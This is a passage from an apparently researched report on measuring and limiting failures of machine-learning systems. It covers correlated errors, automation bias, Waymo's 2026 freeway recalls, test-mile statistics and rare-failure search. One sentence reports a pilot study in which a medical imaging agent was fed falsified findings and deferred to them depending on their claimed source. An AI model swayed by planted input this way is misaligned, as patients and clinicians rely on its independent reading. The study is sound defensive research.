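| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | (no such grade) | Almost every drive | (no such grade) |

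The grades determine how rigorously engineers must develop the part, on a scale from A to D. The standard uses a table, but adding the grades gives the same result. A total of 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in a city. Severity is 3 and exposure is 4. If at least 90% of drivers would brake in time, controllability is 2 and the total is 9, which is level C. In a driverless car no driver can step in, so controllability is 3 and the same failure is level D.

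This grading is a large improvement on counting all errors equally. But the controllability grade assumes someone is paying attention, and the Tempe crash showed how badly that assumption can fail. The severity scale also stops at 3, so a crash that kills one person gets the same grade as one that kills a busload. More importantly for learned systems, engineers grade one vehicle at a time, so a weakness is graded the same whether it is in one car or 4,000.

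### Equal averages, unequal tails

Expected loss similarly doesn't show how losses are distributed. Suppose 100 independent hazards each have a one-in-100 chance of killing one person this year, while another hazard has a one-in-100 chance of killing 100 people. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the distributions are very different.

Financial analysts describe bad outcomes with two measures that apply here. *Value at risk* at the 99% level is the smallest loss that the actual loss has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes. For a loss *L* and a level α, such as 0.99, it is

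$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{E[\max(L - t,\, 0)]}{1-\alpha} \right\}$$

The term after *t* is the expected loss beyond *t*, scaled up because only a share 1 − α of outcomes lies in the tail. The minimum occurs when *t* is the value at risk.

| Measure | 100 independent hazards | One shared hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no deaths | 37% | 99% |
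| Value at risk, 99% | 4 | 0 |
| CVaR, 95% | 3.4 | 20 |
| CVaR, 99% | 4.4 | 100 |

Value at risk makes the shared hazard look perfectly safe because the disaster lies just beyond the 99th percentile. CVaR includes the disaster, but its value depends on the chosen level. At 95%, it also averages in outcomes in which nobody dies.

When deaths happen separately, the developer has a chance to find the weakness after the first one. Simultaneous deaths remove that chance, which is a reason to consider the tail even when the total number of deaths is the same. But a developer who looked only at CVaR might choose a system that kills more people on average. A reasonable compromise is to minimise expected deaths while keeping CVaR below a limit.

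Checking such a limit is harder than setting it. The data have to record harm to people, which a log of model errors doesn't. They also have to cover whole fleets or hospitals over whole periods, so that failures that occur together appear as one large loss. Scoring predictions one at a time would hide the difference between the two columns. The record also has to be long enough to include the tail. With 1,000 periods, the worst 1% is ten observations. If the shared hazard has a one-in-100 chance each year, a century of records has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, and the estimated CVaR would then be zero.

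In practice, analysts have to model how failures might coincide, and the result is only as good as the model. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a way to allow for this kind of ignorance, by analogy with the extra strength that engineers build into a beam. The developer lists the data distributions θ that the system might plausibly meet and chooses the model *h* whose worst shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_h \max_\theta \left( R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta) \right)$$

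*R(h, θ)* is the model's expected loss under θ, and *R\*(θ)* is the lowest loss any model could achieve under θ. This protects against every distribution on the list, but not against changes the developer didn't imagine, such as portable scanners or a pandemic.

### Safeguards that fail together

A safeguard can turn a model error into a harmless event, so it is tempting to multiply the two failure rates. For two readers who each miss a share *p* of cancers, the correct formula has an extra term:

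$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

The correlation ρ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both readers miss exactly the same cases. Suppose a model and a radiologist each miss 10% of cancers. Out of 1,000 patients with cancer, both miss 10 if their misses are independent, 37 if ρ is 0.3, and 100 if ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of patients missed by both, compared with independent misses.

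Adding more readers doesn't help detect cancers that are invisible to all of them. Suppose dense tissue hides 2% of cancers from everyone, each reader misses 10% overall, and the remaining misses are independent. Two readers together then miss 2.7%, three miss 2.1%, and a hundred still miss 2%. This is a common-cause failure, and the only remedy is a safeguard that doesn't share the cause, such as an ultrasound scan.

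A second model may repeat the first model's errors more often than its developers expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure comes from test questions and doesn't carry over to X-rays, but it is a good reason to measure how often two models make the same errors before counting the second as a safeguard.

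Models can also influence each other directly, and a model that accepts another's mistake adds no protection against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, gave false findings to an AI agent that had already stated its own reading of an image. The agent's response depended on the supposed source of the findings.

### Human review

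Human reviewers have the same problem. They accept automated recommendations despite evidence against them, which psychologists call automation bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the evidence in medicine. In the best-known experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

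Those figures show that the effect exists, but they probably overstate its size in a clinic. The researchers invented the suggestions and made far more of them wrong than a real product would, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Physicians in another experiment did about as badly when they thought the same wrong advice came from a human expert, so the weakness isn't specific to advice from machines.

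Studies in pathology found smaller effects. In a randomized crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those the reading got worse because the pathologist adopted the model's error. Assistance improved more readings than it worsened. The 12 exclude cases that the pathologist would have got wrong without the model, which also count toward the rate at which both fail. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that automation bias in pathology occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, though the study had few cases and found signs that the errors were worse when time was short.

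For a safety analysis, the most useful study measured how readers did on cancers that the AI missed. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI didn't mark, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. If readers missed the same shares (29% and 61%) of the cancers missed by a model that misses 10% of all cancers, the model and reader would both miss 2.9% of cancers when the reader worked alone and 6.1% when the reader used the model. The study was small, and the researchers chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors, so the exact figures will not hold elsewhere. The effect is plausible, though, because a reader can check a mark by looking at it, but has to read the whole image as if there were no AI to find cancers it didn't mark.

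It is unclear whether training protects people from being misled by an AI's errors. According to Sánchez, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

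A safeguard can also weaken over time. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI assistance was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they would be a weaker backup when the AI is out of service.

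Dependence between the model and the radiologist lowers the benefit of combining them, but the combination can still beat the old practice. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the standard two readers. The combined miss rate is the model's miss rate multiplied by the rate at which radiologists using the model miss the cancers it missed. A developer may not substitute the radiologists' unaided miss rate. One way to reduce these shared misses is to have readers record their own opinion before they see the model's output. Sánchez describes this pattern of use too, but no study in the review estimates how much it helps.

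### One weakness in every Waymo

Driverless cars have no reader to consult, and a whole fleet can share one weakness. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had this problem twice in 2026. Waymo described the first case in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on April 19. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise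 the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Unlike brake hoses from a bad batch, some of which are sound, every copy of a trained model has the same insufficiency, so the number of failures depends on how many cars meet the triggering condition. Seven cars met it on one day in May. Human drivers don't all share one set of priorities, though badly placed cones might have misled some of them too, and the filing doesn't include a count of any who were.

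Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In one, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) adds that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

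Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and as of November 30 it had no final remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

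Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in either half of the year, but this is weak evidence about how dangerous they are. Even if the 24 incidents described in the two recalls were independent, the absence of collisions would be compatible with a collision rate of up to about 12% per incident, and people work on foot in these zones. Waymo also reports a much better overall crash record than that of human drivers, but that record doesn't establish how dangerous this particular weakness is.

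### One correction for every car

Shared software also makes weaknesses easier to remove. When one human driver learns to respect cones, other drivers learn nothing from it, but Waymo put its corrected software on every driverless vehicle within two weeks. It could also keep the whole fleet off freeways long before the correction was ready.

A rough formula shows how much this is worth. If *N* cars each fail at an average rate *r*, and the company takes a time *T* to respond, the expected number of failures in the meantime is

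$$N \times r \times T$$

Suppose each of 4,000 cars enters a closed lane once every 4,000 days, so the fleet has about one such failure a day. Waymo took 42 days after the May incidents to finish updating its cars. Leaving them on freeways for that long would lead to about 42 more failures, and restricting them within a day would lead to about one. A larger fleet also has its first failure sooner, which reveals the weakness earlier. But the formula gives only an average. If a storm or a faulty map update triggers the weakness everywhere in the same hour, most of the harm happens before anyone can respond.

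A fleet-wide correction may not work. The October and November incidents came after every driverless car had the June software. Waymo attributes them to unusual circumstances, so they may have had a different cause, but California's regulator concluded that the earlier measures hadn't fixed the problem. An update for school buses may also have failed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo stated that all the affected cars had new software to stop them from moving off while a bus still had its red lights flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations under investigation came after the update. Ineffective updates and new mistakes reach the whole fleet as quickly as good updates do. Companies can limit the damage by updating a few cars first, but the other cars then keep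 the old weakness for longer.

Rapid correction also depends on who controls the copies. Waymo owns all of its cars, so it can update them itself. Epic couldn't replace its first sepsis model that way, because each hospital system had to adopt the second version. Many still hadn't done so years later, which left their patients exposed to the first model's weakness.

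## What testing and field records show about failure rates

The estimate *N* × *r* × *T* needs a value for *r*, the rate at which each car fails. This rate is low for deaths and serious injuries, so measuring it takes a great deal of driving.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of a fatal event in any given mile. If the miles are independent, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, which is almost exactly *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To claim with confidence *c* that the true rate is below *p*, a tester keeps driving until this chance has fallen to 1 − *c*. Solving for *n* gives the length of the test:

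$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-c)}{p}$$

For 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the test has to cover three times the average distance between deaths at the rate the tester wants to rule out. Phil Koopman used this rule in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* to estimate that it takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show an average of 100 million miles between fatal crashes.

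The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the formula to driverless cars in 2016. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to pass. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing, but this doesn't mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safer than a human.

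Cars safer than human drivers can also fail the test. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

RAND's figure assumes that the miles are independent and that the conditions and software stay the same. None of these assumptions holds well for a robotaxi fleet. Because the cars share weaknesses, deaths may come in clusters. If they came three at a time, a fleet with the same death rate would on average drive three times as far before the first cluster, and the test would need about 820 million miles. Conditions change with the seasons and when a company expands to a new city. If the company updates its software halfway through the test, each version is tested for only half the distance.

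### Starting from a belief

Developers usually have some reason to think a car is safe before it goes on the road. RAND's formula doesn't account for this, but Bayesian statistics can. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. However, a record with no failures contains little information, so the answer depends mostly on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior.

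Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for less. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, plus a floor that no car could beat. They set the floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines can fail however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method picks the one least favourable to the car. After a clean record, that prior puts all of θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the rate *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. In other words, the car is either no better than the goal or barely too dangerous, which is the hardest pair to tell apart. The test length is then approximately

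$$n = \frac{\ln\frac{c}{1-c} - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{p - \varepsilon}$$

Zhao and colleagues used a goal of 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. They calculated the first and third rows of this table, and the other two come from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as humans |
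|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The required test distance depends on θ, the assessor's initial confidence that the system meets the goal. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs almost exactly the distance RAND calculated, while one who starts out 95% sure needs no testing. The method prevents an assessor from building optimistic assumptions into the shape of the prior, but it doesn't remove this dependence on θ.

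Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on a simple backup, like a subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. If the backup uses no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods and then check how many similarly verified systems proved sound. This is a reasonable argument for a modest goal, such as one failure in 10,000 miles for a farm vehicle. But a car 100 times safer than humans would go more than 9 billion miles between deaths, and no comparable system has a record nearly that long. Zhao and colleagues concede that the belief θ represents may not be justifiable at the level in their example.

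### A death or a new version

One death raises RAND's requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Under the conservative method, with 90% prior confidence, it raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. After a death, the least favourable prior shifts the 90% belief to the floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, where a death would be nearly impossible, so the death counts heavily against the car. If the assessor instead put that belief exactly at the goal, the requirement would be about 500 million miles, roughly a third as many.

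These figures assume that the company puts the death down to bad luck and doesn't change the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the earlier data on deaths may no longer apply if the company redesigns the car.

Software updates cause the same difficulty even if no one has died. Suppose one version has driven the 69 million miles and the company replaces it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version must drive 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it must drive about 170 million. The last figure is more than the original version needed, because the assessor started out 90% confident that the original met the goal but is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one.

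Waymo (2026) says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 19 million miles would take about five weeks, 170 million about ten months, and RAND's 275 million about 16 months. Few software versions are likely to last that long. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports that Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update.

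Waymo instead pools the miles driven by all its software versions. It argues that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet keeps growing. Pooling is a fair way to check whether the fleet has injured fewer people so far, but it gives much weaker evidence about next month's software.

### 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas through June 2026. It compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

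| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's three serious-injury crashes are too far below the human figure of 58 for chance to explain the gap. If the human figure is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. Waymo can show a reduction for serious injuries but not for deaths because serious injuries are much more common, so proportionally less driving is needed to detect a difference.

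The comparison covers only surface streets, so it leaves out the closed freeway lanes that led to the recalls.

### The fatal crashes

By the time Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, and Zipper notes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The crash threw the rider in front of another vehicle, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

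Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It counts them together with serious-injury crashes, and the combined total through June 2026 is three. Unless a police report was missing, at most three crashes in the 271 million miles were fatal.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's example, but it hasn't passed RAND's test, because the test allows no deaths and there have been two. With two deaths, the same standard requires about 580 million miles. Excluding deaths that other drivers caused would reduce the count to zero, but the human rate would have to exclude them too. That would lower that rate and increase the required distance.

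Matthew Raifman, a traffic-safety researcher at Berkeley, divided 127 million miles by two deaths and got one death in 63.5 million miles, which is worse than the American average of one in about 80 million. Two deaths are too few to support that conclusion, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one death in 18 million miles to one in 520 million.

Raifman's comparison also mixes units. The national figure counts each death once, even when the crash involved two vehicles, while a small fleet's figure counts in full every fatal crash involving one of its cars. A fair comparison has to count the human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving around four of Waymo's cities. That is 2.2 per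 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo drove.

If Waymo was in three fatal crashes, average drivers would have had a 15% chance of being in three or fewer. If it was in two, they would have had a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. The record suggests that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than average drivers, but the evidence does not meet the usual standard of proof. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to judge fatal crashes alone, and Koopman estimates that a clear answer will take about 2 billion miles.

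### How IIHS counted

The IIHS study is valuable because Waymo's figures come from Waymo itself. The study used crash reports that US regulators require, but reporting differences complicated the comparison with human drivers. Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report any contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police.

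Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, events on private property, events with a human driving, and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes, and they counted every maybe as a yes.

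Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They were in no fatal crashes, but average drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of also having none over the same distance.

The obvious weakness of this comparison is that the researchers judged which crashes people would report only for robotaxis. Lenient judgements could have made Waymo look safer than it is. But they counted 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample as reportable. That number would have to be about 203 for the difference to disappear, and no plausible change in judgement would raise it that much.

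Some of the detailed results are much less certain. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos at a 40% lower rate than they did human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval includes zero difference. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

### Which humans

Waymo and IIHS agree closely on the reduction in injury crashes, yet their human rates are far apart.

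| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, all cities | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

Waymo's estimate of the crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times IIHS's. Part of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to police and raises its estimate by nearly half to include them. Most of the rest probably comes from the areas covered. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. IIHS uses the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo didn't operate.

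Waymo's approach suits the question better because it compares its cars with people driving on the same streets, but it requires more modelling. The estimated reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco depends on the method, at 90% in Waymo's analysis and 76% in IIHS's. Across all cities, the estimates are 82% and 81%. Since two such different methods give similar overall results, the overall reduction is unlikely to be an artefact of either one.

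Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This makes them suitable for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent by replacing average driving, but too easy a standard for deciding whether a car drives well. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites an estimate by Koopman that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles per death. At that rate, the failure-free test would take about 600 million miles. Sober professional drivers would be the most natural comparison for a robotaxi, but Waymo says no public data exist on their crashes and mileage across the range of outcomes it studies.

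Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt. IIHS found this effect in its data, where 81% of the empty Waymos' crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% of the occupied ones'. But empty seats can't explain the 82% drop in crashes that opened airbags, since airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. They also can't explain the 93% drop in crashes that injured pedestrians.

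Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, objects that Waymo's crash record includes an unknown amount of help from remote staff. The crash rate covers the whole system, including those staff, so their help doesn't make it wrong. But the rate might not hold if Waymo expanded its fleet faster than its remote staff.

Henry Liu, who runs a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly fills that gap, although it still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said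 current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Rates by situation

Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes shows how much its advantage over human drivers varies between situations.

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% fewer |
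| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% fewer |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are of the last type. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag opened. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, often at a red light or stop sign. In nearly all the crashes where Waymo plausibly made a mistake, its vehicle had stopped in the wrong place or for too long. Waymo wrote these descriptions itself, but they fit the pattern in the table.

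One of the 78 shows what the comparison with humans can miss. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. The human data leave out untouched vehicles too, so the rule is consistent. But a car that stops when it reaches the limits of its operating domain may cause more crashes of this kind than a human driver does.

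Breaking a crash rate down by situation also requires the mileage driven in each situation. IIHS found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars might drive worse at night, or they might do a larger share of their driving then. Nobody outside the company can tell, because the published mileage doesn't separate day from night.

Each new situation starts with little evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but over the same 8.6 million miles, average drivers would have been in only about two such crashes, with a 15% chance of none. Zhao and colleagues treat a new city like a new software version, so the 19 million and 170 million mile figures also apply to a new city. Demonstrating RAND's bound separately in ten situations would take ten tests of 275 million miles each, which is why developers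 also use simulation that concentrates on rare events.

### A randomized comparison

Medical researchers can avoid the argument about benchmarks by assigning patients at random. The Swedish mammography trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Both groups came from the same population and attended the same screening programme, so the researchers didn't have to model what would have happened without the AI.

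AI-supported reading found more cancers, but that doesn't mean it missed fewer harmful ones, since some of the extra cancers may grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A better measure of failure is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

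In the trial, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Given the detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, this implies about 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.8 without, or roughly 82 and 94 in groups of 53,000. Chance would often produce a difference of 12. The data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI to a sixth more.

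Missed cancers are too rare to measure precisely, even in a trial of 106,000 women. A trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% drop in missed cancers. The 106,000-woman trial does make a large increase unlikely, which is useful to a hospital that wants AI mainly to save radiologists' time. It also suggests that AI may reduce missed cancers, but doesn't prove it. Because the trial tested particular software, its results may not apply to a later version, as with a robotaxi update.

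### 30,000 trials or 150 million

Some developers would rather certify a model before anyone uses it. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose doing this in two stages. A public authority would set a maximum acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then use statistical tests to calculate an upper bound on the model's true failure rate, without access to its internals. Separating the stages is sensible because deciding how much risk people should bear is a political choice, unlike measuring it. Levy and Perl take the idea from aviation, where a critical function may fail at most once in a billion hours. Testing that limit would take about 340,000 years without a failure, so aircraft makers also rely on strict control of software development.

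How much testing a certificate needs depends heavily on the statistics. Suppose the criterion is one failure in 10,000 trials, with 95% confidence, and the model passes every trial. The exact binomial calculation, which is RAND's formula before the approximation, requires about 30,000 trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives a different answer. It limits the chance that the true average *μ* exceeds the observed average by *t* or more, for any independent results that lie between 0 and 1:

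$$P(\mu - \hat\mu \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

With an observed average of zero and *t* equal to 1/10,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires *n* to be about 150 million, which is 5,000 times as many trials as the binomial calculation requires for the same claim. The inequality is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever pattern the results follow, so it has to allow for results that vary as widely as the limits permit. Pass-or-fail results with a rate near zero hardly vary, and the binomial calculation needs fewer trials because it takes this into account. A tester who counts failures should therefore use the binomial. Hoeffding's inequality is meant for averages of scores, where the results aren't simply pass or fail.

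Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. If a stop-sign detector passes on 30,000 camera frames that come from 500 approaches, the developer has closer to 500 trials than 30,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 170 approaches.

Levy and Perl's tool RoMA needs far fewer samples because it relies on a stronger assumption. It makes small random changes to an input, such as an image, and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often they would cross a set threshold, even if none did in the sample. A related tool, gRoMA, averages these estimates over many inputs and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average.

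The estimate depends on how well the bell curve fits at its far end, where the sample holds little or no data. Suppose one change in 10,000 makes the model behave completely differently. A sample of 1,000 changes has a 90% chance of containing none of these, so the scores can fit the curve well while the estimate misses the failures. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this, because it covers only the error from averaging over a limited number of inputs, not errors in the individual estimates. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve doesn't always fit. They also cite a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks, in which RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact failure probabilities. If that means one percentage point, the error could be 100 times as large as a failure-rate limit of one in 10,000.

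## Finding rare failures and proving their absence

Random tests, such as the small changes RoMA makes to an image, seldom reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. Developers can search for such a failure, estimate how probable it is, or prove that it can't happen within stated limits. People often mistake one of these results for another. If a search finds a scenario in which a simulated car hits a cyclist, developers know the car has a weakness but not how often it matters. A search that finds nothing may have covered the wrong scenarios. And even if developers prove that slight changes in brightness never alter a detector's output, the detector may still miss people in the rain.

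### Searching simulated scenarios

Most searches take place in simulation, where a crash injures nobody. The developer describes a scenario by a set of numbers, such as the speed of the car ahead, when it brakes and the distance to the nearest pedestrian. A search program runs one scenario, records the outcome and picks the next. If the simulator measures how close the car came to a collision, the program can keep choosing scenarios that bring it closer to one. When the only recorded outcome is whether the car crashed, the program has no information to guide its choices until it finds the first crash.

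Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind got around this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) by learning from weaker versions of the system. A program that learns by trial and error fails often early in its training, so they trained a second network on the starting conditions and outcomes of those early runs to predict which conditions lead to failure. To test the finished program, they drew many random starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the program failed. They tried the method on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over.

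| Task | Random runs | Guided runs |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure of the car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure of the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the car's failure rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |

To have a 95% chance of finding one fall, random testing would have needed more runs than the humanoid's entire training. Guided testing cut the work of finding a fall about 3,000 times, but it cut the work of estimating the fall rate only 34 times. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, whereas a search can stop at the first failure.

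The method works only if the finished program fails in ways related to its earlier failures. A simpler approach, which replays the starting conditions that caused failures in training, shows the risk. It usually found a fall in far fewer runs than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid, which had learned to handle those conditions and still fell in others.

Any such search also depends on the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the car. Suppose a simulator gives the right crash rate for one version of the driving software, but the next version has a one-in-100-million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulated drivers may not get confused, because nobody had reason to model that reaction. This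 objection matters more when a search finds no crashes, because engineers can use a test track to check a crash that the search does find.

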